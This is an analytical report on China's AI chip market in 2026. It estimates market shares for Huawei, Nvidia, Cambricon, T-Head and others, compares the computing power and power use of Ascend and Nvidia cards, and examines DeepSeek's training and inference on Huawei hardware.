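**MetaX**, which also makes GPUs, had published only a forecast of its third-quarter results when 郑 (2026) compared the listed chipmakers in *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收*. The forecast implies a first-half profit of about 612 million yuan on revenue of 1.32 billion, and a third-quarter result between a loss of 25 million and a profit of 105 million. A chipmaker's margin rarely falls that sharply while its sales rise, so much of the first-half profit was probably a one-off gain.

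### Makers that supply a parent

T-Head and Kunlunxin together shipped about 220,000 cards in the first half, more than twice as many as Cambricon. Neither publishes separate accounts, partly because of a bookkeeping rule.

Suppose T-Head delivers 10,000 cards to Alibaba's cloud business at 40,000 yuan each. T-Head records a sale of 400 million yuan, and the cloud business records a matching purchase. Alibaba's accountants cancel the two, because a group can't earn revenue by selling to itself. Alibaba reports revenue from the cards only as outside customers rent them, so it is spread over several years and mixed with charges for electricity, storage and software. If Alibaba uses the cards to run its own shopping app, they produce no cloud revenue.

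If Alibaba had bought 10,000 cards from Cambricon at 60,000 yuan each instead, Cambricon would have reported 600 million yuan of chip revenue straight away. IDC would count 10,000 cards either way, but only the Cambricon purchase would count toward market share based on reported chip revenue. That measure therefore understates the share of in-house makers and overstates everyone else's, including Huawei's and Nvidia's.

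Analysts can value the in-house cards at an estimated price, but the result depends on the price they choose. Alibaba could charge its cloud business what a card costs to make or what a rival's card sells for, and it does not have to tell investors which.

**T-Head's** best public revenue figure comes from Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who said in March 2026 that the unit's annualised chip revenue had reached the level of 10 billion yuan, 字母榜 reports. Divided by the 265,000 cards IDC counted for 2025, that is about 38,000 yuan a card, well below Cambricon's average. The comparison is rough, because Wu gave only an order of magnitude and may have included sales within Alibaba.

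Alibaba's accounts became even less informative in August, when it combined T-Head and its cloud business in one segment. The segment had revenue of 48.4 billion yuan in the quarter to June. A quarter of Wu's 10 billion yuan would be about 5% of that, so T-Head could double its sales without investors being able to tell from the accounts.

The Zhenwu M890, one of T-Head's current chips, has more than 650 customers outside Alibaba. Alibaba may still buy most of the chips, since one large cloud company can buy more than hundreds of small customers combined. Alibaba plans to start mass production of a newer chip, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027. It has reportedly decided to support a separate stock market listing for T-Head, though no date is public.

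**Kunlunxin's** main chip is the P800. Baidu used it for most of its own inference before offering it to other companies, which gave Kunlunxin a large and forgiving first customer. Kunlunxin has since had some success with outside customers. In a tender for inference hardware from China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, it won 70% of two lots and all of a third lot.

Baidu wants to list Kunlunxin separately and filed confidentially in Hong Kong in January 2026. Kunlunxin was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion, according to The Information, while Baidu, which controls it, was worth about $36 billion as a whole. A listing would require Kunlunxin to disclose its revenue and how much of it came from Baidu.

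**Enflame** is a separate company that listed in Shanghai in 2026, but it depends on one buyer about as much as an in-house chip unit does. Tencent is its largest shareholder, with 20%, and supplied 84% of its revenue in 2025. All of those sales count as revenue because Tencent doesn't control Enflame, so the line between in-house units and separate chipmakers can be arbitrary.

Tencent is also developing its own chip, the Zixiao, mainly for its own use. It released a second version in July and plans to deploy 100,000 cards by the end of the year, about as many as Cambricon shipped in the first half. If these replace Enflame's cards, Enflame's reported revenue will fall even if Tencent uses as many Chinese chips as before.

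TrendForce forecast in June that internet companies' own chips would grow from 20% of the AI server market in 2025 to 23% in 2026, Deng writes, while Chinese chip suppliers' share would rise from 46% to 56%. IDC's figures for T-Head and Kunlunxin add up to 11%, up from less than 10% in 2025. TrendForce's figure for in-house chips is higher partly because TrendForce measures a narrower market, and it may also include companies such as Tencent. Based on both firms' numbers, in-house chips appear to be gaining market share, but more slowly than suppliers' chips.

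### AMD and the remaining 19%

The makers that IDC's published shares leave out shipped about 377,000 cards in the first half of 2026. For 2025, the equivalent group breaks down as follows:

- AMD: about 160,000
- MetaX: about 66,000
- Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese GPU maker: about 50,000
- other Chinese makers, presumably including Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame: about 143,000

No separate shipment figures for 2026 appear to be public, but the accounts of MetaX and Moore Threads allow a rough estimate. MetaX's cards seem to be cheap. Its revenue was about 1.24 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. At the same rate, full-year revenue would be 1.65 billion yuan, or 25,000 yuan for each card that IDC counted. The two companies' combined revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.06 billion yuan, which would equal 51,000 cards at Cambricon's average price or 122,000 at MetaX's.

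If AMD kept to its 2025 pace, it shipped another 80,000 cards, leaving 175,000 to 246,000 for Iluvatar CoreX, Biren, Enflame and the rest. In all of 2025, Iluvatar CoreX and the unnamed makers, including Moore Threads, shipped about 193,000. Either these small companies at least roughly doubled their pace, or AMD sold much more in China than before.

IDC counted 313,000 GPUs from makers other than Nvidia in the half-year. That limits how many AMD can have sold, because the total also includes MetaX, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX. Bernstein forecast a 12% share for AMD. If that means a share of cards, AMD would have sold 241,000, leaving only 72,000 for all the Chinese GPU makers combined. MetaX alone averaged 33,000 per half-year in 2025, so the 12% is more believable as a share of revenue.

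It also matters whether IDC counts Hygon's accelerators, which resemble GPUs, as GPUs. Adding Hygon's cards to those of Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon raises their combined share of the non-GPU market from 88% to 94%, close to the 95% that press reports give for the four alone. IDC may therefore count Hygon as a non-GPU maker, and its name may have been dropped from the list. If IDC counts Hygon's cards as GPUs instead, at most 253,000 remain for AMD and the other Chinese GPU makers, which further reduces AMD's possible share.

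IDC tracked 11 Chinese suppliers, two of which did not increase their shipments. Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网 names the two. They are unlikely to include Huawei, whose shipments nearly doubled, or four companies whose first-half revenue grew: Hygon (67%), Moore Threads (about 145%), MetaX (about 45%) and Cambricon (roughly 100%). Revenue can grow while card shipments fall, but only if the average price rises faster than revenue.

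Kunlunxin could have shrunk only if it shipped more than two thirds of its 2025 cards in the first half of that year, when the overall market was smaller than in the second half. T-Head is harder to rule out, because it would have shrunk if 54% of its 2025 shipments came in the first half. The companies most likely to have shrunk are still among those with no published share for 2026, such as Iluvatar CoreX, Biren or Enflame.

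### One leader or several

AMD's missing figure is the main obstacle to calculating a combined Chinese share. The table gives the result for four assumptions.

| AMD's cards, Jan–Jun 2026 | All Chinese makers | Chinese makers without Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66% | 38% |
| 80,000 (its 2025 pace) | 62% | 34% |
| 160,000 (twice that pace) | 58% | 30% |
| 241,000 (12% of the market) | 54% | 26% |

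Chinese makers had 41% of the market in 2025, or 21% excluding Huawei. Their combined share passed 50% in the first half of 2026 under any of these assumptions. If AMD kept its 2025 pace, the Chinese makers other than Huawei shipped 678,000 cards, the same number as Nvidia.

T-Head and Kunlunxin have a combined share of 11%, and they pass Nvidia only when Huawei's 28% is included. 虎嗅's summary of the 字母榜 commentary mistakenly puts the two companies ahead of Nvidia without Huawei.

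Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker, but it isn't displacing the others. Its share of Chinese makers' card shipments was 49% in 2025 and about 46% in the first half of 2026, assuming AMD kept its earlier pace. For Huawei's share to have stayed at 49%, AMD would have had to ship about 167,000 cards in those six months, more than it shipped in all of 2025.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal sellers score 2,000. China's AI card market scored about 3,500 in 2025 and about 2,100 in the first half of 2026, so it went from the equivalent of fewer than three equal sellers to nearly five. Most of the drop came from Nvidia's decline, and the score would rise again if Huawei took over Nvidia's old position. Bernstein's forecast shares would put it at around 2,800.

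Huawei's lead over its Chinese rivals is much larger when measured by revenue. At its 2025 average price, Huawei would have earned about 37 billion yuan from AI cards in the first half. Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX together earned 9.1 billion. Adding all of Hygon's revenue, including sales of ordinary processors, brings the rivals' total to only about half of Huawei's estimated revenue. Counting T-Head's and Kunlunxin's internal deliveries as sales would narrow the gap, but their 220,000 cards would add only about 8 billion at T-Head's apparent price of 38,000 yuan per card.

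Large orders could also strengthen Huawei later in the year. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly reserved more than 450,000 Ascend 950PRs for over 47.5 billion yuan. That is nearly four fifths of the number of cards Huawei shipped to all customers in the first half. At about 106,000 yuan ($15,000) per card, the price is far above Huawei's 2025 average, so Huawei's share of revenue could rise even if its share of cards does not.

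Combined revenue at three of Huawei's Chinese rivals, Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX, was 39% to 52% higher in the third quarter than in an average quarter of the first half. To hold its position against them, Huawei would have had to increase its AI chip revenue as quickly, but it doesn't publish that figure.

The largest buyers also have good reasons to support several suppliers. Tencent orders Huawei's chips, owns a fifth of Enflame and designs the Zixiao. Alibaba orders from Huawei while T-Head competes with Huawei for outside customers. Each can use its own chip to bargain over price and has an alternative if Huawei can't deliver. As long as they can get enough cards elsewhere, Huawei will find it much harder to reach half of the market than to pass Nvidia.

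## Converting cards into computing power

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards and 572,000 Huawei cards in China in the first half of 2026 but hasn't said which models they were, so its figures don't show which company supplied more computing power. Huawei supplied more than four times as much as Nvidia if every Nvidia card was an H20, but Nvidia supplied 50% more than Huawei if every one was an H200.

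### What each card can do

Chips work faster on less precise numbers. A parameter can take 16, 8 or 4 bits of memory, and each halving roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second, provided it has circuits for the shorter format. A speed rating therefore means little unless the precision is given. Nvidia's brochures often list ratings for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros and doubles the rating. The table uses the lower "dense" ratings.

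| Card | Trillion operations a second | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 780 (16-bit) | 0.79 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | not given |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.51 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | not given |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.51 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | not given |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
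| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500–5,000 (8-bit) | 2.3–2.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,100–1,400 W |

The B300 was Nvidia's top chip in volume production during IDC's half-year. Its speed and power depend on the server around it.

The speeds for Huawei's chips come from a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), which gave no power ratings. Xu gave speeds for individual 950 series chips, but for the 910C he gave only the speed of a machine containing 384 of them. That machine delivers up to 300,000 trillion operations a second, or about 781 trillion per chip. Xu didn't state the precision, but the figure is almost certainly for 16-bit numbers, because the 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, according to Epoch AI. The 950PR's memory figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and Epoch AI puts the 910C's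 memory bandwidth at twice the 950PR's.

The H100-equivalent figures compare each card with an H100 at the same precision. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100. At 8 bits, an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so the newer 950PR counts as only 0.51. A customer with an 8-bit model might still prefer the 950PR, because it does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the 910C may do only 780 trillion.

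Huawei probably made the 950 smaller on purpose. According to Epoch, the 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400. Every wafer has some defects, and a smaller die is less likely to contain one. The 950PR also appears to use cheaper memory than HBM, which explains why its bandwidth is half the 910C's.

The only public comparison with the H20 is roughly in line with these ratings. Huawei launched the Atlas 350 accelerator in spring 2026 and claimed nearly three times the H20's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If the card uses the 950PR, it should be 3.4 times as fast as the H20, based on its 8-bit rating.

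Huawei's cards compare better with Nvidia's best on performance per dollar than on raw performance. At 4-bit precision, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either of Huawei's 950 cards. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which cuts Nvidia's advantage per dollar to 3.4 times. At those prices, the two cards offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. However, the 950DT has no authoritative public price, so these ratios could easily change.

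### Multiplying the cards by their ratings

If all 572,000 of Huawei's cards were 910Cs, they would provide 452,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, at 0.79 per card, and a total memory bandwidth of 1.83 million terabytes a second, at 3.2 terabytes a second per card. The table shows the same calculations for other cases.

| Assumption | Computing power, H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth, million TB/s |
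|---|---|---|
| Huawei: all 910C | 452,000 | 1.83 |
| Huawei: all 950PR | 289,000 | 0.92 |
| Nvidia: all H20 | 102,000 | 2.71 |
| Nvidia: all H200 | 678,000 | 3.25 |

Huawei's and Nvidia's total computing power would be equal if the average Nvidia card were worth 0.67 H100-equivalents (452,000 ÷ 678,000), or about 1,320 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is more than four times the rating of an H20 and two thirds that of an H200. If Nvidia had shipped only those two models, about 412,000 of its cards, or 61%, would have had to be H200s to match Huawei. If Huawei had shipped only 950PRs, the required Nvidia average would fall to 0.43 H100-equivalents.

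Nvidia's cards would match Huawei's in total memory bandwidth at 2.7 terabytes a second per Nvidia card if Huawei's were all 910Cs, or 1.35 if they were all 950PRs. The H20 and H200 are both well above these figures, so Nvidia leads in either case. If all of Nvidia's cards were H20s, Huawei would have 4.4 times as much total arithmetic capacity, while Nvidia would have 1.5 times as much total bandwidth. Huawei's cards would then be better for training or processing long prompts, and Nvidia's for producing answers one token at a time.

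### A more likely mix of cards

Neither extreme is realistic, because Huawei shipped at least two models in the half-year and most of the Nvidia cards were probably neither H20s nor H200s.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. If the 572,000 first-half cards were split between the 950PR and 910C in the same proportion as in the full-year estimate, they averaged 0.61 H100-equivalents each, or about 348,000 in total.

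That figure would be lower if IDC's count included older 910Bs. The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, so a 910B is worth about 0.39. Epoch includes no 910Bs in its 2026 estimate, but it assumes that Huawei made roughly 300,000 of them and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Some of those 910Bs may have shipped later. If a third of the cards in IDC's count were 910Bs and the rest 910Cs, Huawei's total would be 377,000. If all of them were 910Bs, it would be 226,000.

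The change of models also slows Huawei's growth when measured in computing power. Its card shipments rose by 13% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. With Epoch's production mix for each period, the average card's rating fell from 0.66 to 0.61 H100-equivalents, so the computing power Huawei shipped rose by only about 4%. Production mix is an imperfect guide to shipments in a given half-year, but a switch from the 910C to the 950PR would certainly make card counts overstate growth in H100-equivalents.

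Nvidia's average is harder to estimate. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence for gaming and workstation chips that reach 4,800 units of total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations a second by their bit length. At 8-bit precision, the limit is 600 trillion operations a second, or 0.303 H100-equivalents. If all 678,000 Nvidia cards had been gaming and workstation products below that limit, they would have supplied at most 206,000 H100-equivalents, well below Huawei's likely total.

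Such cards would probably also provide less total memory bandwidth than Huawei's. Epoch lists even Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation card at only 1.6 terabytes a second, so 678,000 of them would total 1.08 million terabytes a second, compared with 1.25 million for Huawei's likely mix.

Smuggled chips are much faster. Half of Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 140,000 chips, with an average rating of about 1.7 H100-equivalents. The next table is based on the assumptions that smuggling continued at that rate and that IDC counted every smuggled chip. It also includes the roughly 40,000 H200s that have entered China since December 2025, and uses ratings between the H20's and the licence limit for the remaining cards.

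| Nvidia cards | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled data-centre chips | 140,000 | 240,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| All others | 498,000 | 75,000–151,000 |
| Total | 678,000 | 355,000–431,000 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia is slightly to moderately ahead of Huawei's 348,000 H100-equivalents. About a quarter of Nvidia's cards supply at least 65% of its computing power. With Epoch's low estimate of smuggling, Nvidia's total drops to between 222,000 and 311,000, and Huawei leads. If IDC missed all the smuggled chips, the 678,000 Nvidia cards it counted represent only 136,000 to 233,000 H100-equivalents, but the smuggled chips would still have reached China and would have to be added to that total.

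Huawei therefore very probably supplied more computing power than Nvidia through lawful sales, even though it shipped fewer cards. If smuggled chips are included, the available figures are too rough to tell which company supplied more. Rated speeds also don't reflect differences in software, which generally lets users get closer to the rated speed on Nvidia's chips than on Huawei's.

### Linking weaker chips together

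Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Xu has said mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing for a long time, and Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) describes clusters of lower-performance chips as a way around US sanctions.

Huawei's 384-chip machine, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, fills 16 racks and does 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision (one PFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations a second). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack does 180 PFLOPS at the same precision. Huawei's machine therefore does two thirds more computing with over five times as many chips.

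Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these 384-chip SuperPoDs by September 2025, according to Xu, and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The roughly 700 added that year would have needed about 270,000 cards. Huawei shipped about 1.08 million cards in the year to June 2026, by IDC's count, so perhaps a quarter of them went into these SuperPoDs. Most customers still seem to run Ascend cards in smaller systems, where clustering doesn't make up for a slow chip.

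The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger. Its 8,192 Ascend 950DTs take up 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres, and should deliver 8,000 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision. In 2025 Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's then-upcoming NVL144 system, with 56.8 times as many processors.

In that comparison, each Nvidia chip does about 17 times as much computing as each Huawei chip, since Huawei needs 114 times as many packaged chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. The Nvidia system fits in one rack and has 72 packaged chips with two dies each. Nvidia was then counting dies, but has since renamed the system NVL72 to reflect the number of packaged chips.

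#### UnifiedBus and the 800 gigabytes

Chips in a cluster exchange data using a protocol, a shared set of rules. Nvidia uses NVLink inside a rack and usually InfiniBand between racks. Huawei uses UnifiedBus for both. In the transcript published by 芯智讯, Liao Heng compares Nvidia's method to a journey with changes between plane, train and car. Liao says switching protocols takes at least a microsecond, while a packet can cross between the two levels of Huawei's network in about 150 nanoseconds.

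Xu's figures for bandwidth between racks, up to 800 gigabytes a second for Huawei and 200 for Nvidia, give Huawei a fourfold advantage. Epoch's figures support this for the 384-chip machine. Nvidia's link carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction and the 910C's carries about 400, so Xu appears to have counted both directions for both companies.

Inside the rack, Nvidia is faster. These are the speeds per chip in one direction, with the time each would take to move 10 gigabytes:

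| Link | Speed | Time for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, inside the 72-chip rack | 900 GB/s | 11 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Blackwell, between racks | 100 GB/s | 100 milliseconds |
| Huawei, anywhere in the 384-chip SuperPoD | 400 GB/s | 25 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin, inside the 72-chip rack | 1,800 GB/s | 6 milliseconds |

Huawei's advantage between racks matters when a job needs more than 72 Nvidia chips and the software can't keep most of the traffic inside each rack. A job that fits on 72 chips doesn't use Nvidia's slow links between racks. Xu's Nvidia figures are also for Blackwell, although the faster Rubin racks were due in the same half-year as the Atlas 950.

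In the 384-chip machine, every chip can send at full speed at the same time. Epoch doubts that this is possible with the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips. They are connected in racks of 64, with 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the machine, so data for a distant chip passes through several shared links. Each chip is rated to send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network and to receive as much, but much less may arrive if many chips send across the machine at once.

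Huawei doesn't publish the Atlas 950's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a machine can send data to the other half. Without that number, or results from customers' own work, it is hard to assess the claim that up to a million processors can work as one computer. A cluster of 256,000 cards was still being deployed and tested when Xu and Liao described it in September.

Some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, suit a very large SuperPoD better than others. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores fewer and reads less from memory. The chips then exchange many short messages, for which low latency matters more than high bandwidth. Epoch considers these models a real opportunity for Huawei, provided the company's software can keep most traffic between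 neighbouring chips.

According to Epoch, Nvidia could connect thousands of chips in the same layered way, but it would have to accept more switches, more failures and uneven speeds, and its stronger chips give it less reason to do so. This explanation is more convincing than Xu's argument that Nvidia was unable to build larger linked systems. Nvidia also plans a 576-chip system for 2028.

### What the extra chips cost in electricity

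SemiAnalysis estimated that a 384-chip SuperPoD draws about 559 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack. That is 1.86 kilowatts per PFLOPS for Huawei and 0.81 for Nvidia, so the same computation takes 2.3 times as much electricity on Huawei's machine. Optical links and switches add to the power that the chips use.

GB200 racks would need about 242 kilowatts to match one SuperPoD's 300 PFLOPS, which is 317 kilowatts less than the SuperPoD uses. Over a year of constant use, the SuperPoD would use an extra 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, costing about $220,000 at an assumed price of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. That yearly cost is about 6% of the price of the SuperPoD's 384 cards, which would be about $3.5 million at Huawei's average 2025 revenue per card.

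A buyer who can't get enough chips can tolerate that expense. Getting enough power can be harder than paying for it. A thousand SuperPoDs at full load would draw 559 megawatts, as much as a fairly large power station produces. Liao cited the electricity supply to a single campus as one reason for designing clusters of around 200,000 cards.

Huawei has no electricity disadvantage against the H20 in computation. The H20 uses 400 watts for 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2.7 watts per trillion, while the whole SuperPoD, including its network, uses about 1.9. The H20 still uses far less power to read memory, at 100 watts for each terabyte a second against roughly 455 for the SuperPoD. The H20 figures cover only the chip, but doubling them to allow for the rest of the server would still leave its memory figure well below the SuperPoD's.

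Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. If Rubin achieves this in use, the SuperPoD's successors will need to be far more power-efficient to keep the electricity gap from widening.

### How the gap per chip may change

Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. At 4-bit precision, it puts Nvidia's advantage at 6.75 times in 2026 and about 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024.

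The forecast depends mainly on manufacturing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with the 960 and again with the 970, but Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make manufacturing failures more expensive.

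Huawei has since brought its plans forward. DoNews's *2026华为全联接大会* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Wang Tao, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR for the third quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, adds that the 960PR's 4-bit speed will be double what was expected. That would be 8 PFLOPS, if the expectation was the 4 PFLOPS in Huawei's 2025 plan.

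Epoch's estimates imply about 35 PFLOPS for Rubin, which gives the following gaps at 4-bit precision:

| Period | Huawei | Nvidia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 950PR: 2 PFLOPS | B300: 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| End of 2026 | 950DT: 2 PFLOPS | Rubin: about 35 PFLOPS | 17.5 times |
| Early 2027 | 960DT: 4 PFLOPS, if as planned in 2025 | Rubin: about 35 PFLOPS | about 9 times |
| Late 2027 | 960PR: 8 PFLOPS, if doubled | Rubin: about 35 PFLOPS | about 4 times |

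The gap of 17.5 times may therefore last only a few months, particularly since Epoch cites reports that Nvidia's next system, Rubin Ultra, has slipped to 2028. The last row should be read with caution because a chip can get faster at 4-bit precision without getting faster at anything else. Huawei's new Ascend 960 SuperPoD has 4,096 cards and 8,000 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision, or just under 2 PFLOPS a card, which matches what Huawei had planned a year earlier.

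Huawei can also launch a chip some time before customers can buy it in quantity. Wang said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use at scale, but Xu said at the same conference that those with the 950DT were still in testing. Wang may have meant machines with the 950PR.

The gap in memory bandwidth should change less. The B300 reads memory twice as fast as the 950DT. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory and read 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, which is 2.3 times as fast.

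Chinese customers can't lawfully buy a B300 or a Rubin without a US licence, so the H200 is a more practical comparison for them. The 950DT has half the H200's 8-bit speed and 83% of its memory bandwidth. If Huawei delivers the 960DT as described, it will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory and bandwidth. Each 960DT in Huawei's shipment count would then represent about twice the computing power of a 950 and about 2.6 times that of a 910B.

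## What each company's chips are used for

Chinese AI developers now run models on Huawei's Ascend chips in everyday service, but there is little evidence that any developer other than Huawei has trained a leading model mainly on them. When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, the South China Morning Post wrote that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on advanced US chips for training. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, has gone furthest in moving to Ascend and is the best-documented case.

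### What DeepSeek trained V4 on

In August 2025, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Reports conflict on how much of the training used Huawei chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. Huawei's version is safer because the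 company had an incentive to claim as much as it could.

Part of V4-Flash is not much of V4. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of tokens:

- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion parameters × 32 trillion tokens = 2.5 trillion trillion operations
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens = 9.7 trillion trillion operations

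V4-Flash took about a fifth of the total, so Ascend's contribution was smaller than that.

According to zerofuturetech's newsletter post *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek's technical report doesn't state which hardware was used for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text), but it was almost certainly Nvidia's because no alternative exists at this scale. That reason is weak, but some details in the report are better evidence. To make training reproducible, DeepSeek's engineers gave each "SM" its own memory buffer. SM (streaming multiprocessor) is Nvidia's name for a processing unit in its GPUs. The engineers also checked their code against hand-written CUDA versions and matched the behaviour of Nvidia's compiler. These choices would be strange if most of the training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips.

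DeepSeek may pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. 中财网's *昇腾960超节点提前量产 芯模协同加速国产AI算力突围* (2026) reported the plan in November, but it summarises brokers' notes and doesn't attribute the plan to anyone at DeepSeek.

### Running V4 on Ascend

The evidence on inference is much firmer. DeepSeek's engineers tested one of V4's main speed improvements on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method divides the model's experts into small groups, so a chip can compute with one group while data for the next is still arriving. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives a single range for both makes of chip. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the code.

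The same report gives some reason to doubt that V4-Pro benefits much from Huawei's fast links. DeepSeek calculated that each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second in the model, and that bandwidth beyond that brings diminishing returns. By that ratio, an Ascend 950DT needs about 163 gigabytes per second, while Huawei rates its link at about 2,000, or 1,000 in each direction.

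V4 ran on Huawei's Ascend A2, A3 and 950 products on launch day, and Cambricon's chips also supported it. According to TrendForce, only Nvidia had previously offered launch-day support, and other chips typically lagged by months.

DeepSeek's next step came on 30 September, when it released programming tools for Ascend, each matching one it had earlier released for Nvidia. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) lists them:

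- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- DeepEP moves data between chips.
- FlashMLA handles sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only the most relevant parts of a long text.
- TileKernels covers routine calculations and memory access.
- DeepSelect picks out the data that a calculation needs.

The release also included a compiler for TileLang, a programming language that works on several makes of chip. DeepSeek said that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. It had also developed a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

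On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. It supports both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950, and was already handling substantial customer traffic for V4.1-Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens a second after that.

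These are good speeds for a commercial service, but the short wait is due to caching as well as the chips, because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input and stored the results. The figures show that Ascend works in production, but without a matching test on Nvidia hardware, they don't show how it compares with Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek put revenue at 118 yuan ($17.60) per card per hour at off-peak prices, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published in the state-run Global Times. At the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for a 950DT, a card in constant use would earn back its price in 47 days, before the costs of servers, electricity and staff. A company earning that much per card will buy nearly any card it can get, so its purchases are weak evidence that it prefers Huawei.

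The live service is inference, but some coverage has confused it with training. One commentator quoted by Chu described it as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips".

### Why moving from CUDA to CANN is costly

Huawei decided not to make its Ascend chips compatible with CUDA. In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, the company's rotating chairman says that heavy investment in compatibility would be wasted if CUDA became unavailable. The decision protects Huawei if Nvidia or Washington cuts off access to CUDA, but developers have to convert their CUDA software to run on Ascend.

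Most AI programmers write in PyTorch, a framework in which one line of code can specify a large matrix multiplication. PyTorch passes each operation to a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that on Ascend, an add-on called torch_npu matches PyTorch's operations to kernels in CANN. A model built from common operations may therefore need few changes to run on Ascend.

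When CANN has no kernel for an operation, the program may stop, or it may send the work without warning to the server's CPU, which is far slower. *ds4 ascend*, a project to run V4-Flash on two Ascend devices, has a setting that makes the program fail in such cases, so that missing operations are easy to find.

Programmers then have to write the missing kernels. They can't translate CUDA code line by line, because an Ascend chip has separate units for matrix operations and simpler arithmetic, and the programmer controls how data moves between those units and memory. A kernel in AscendC, Huawei's language for writing kernels, also needs a second program on the server's main processor to divide up the data and schedule the job.

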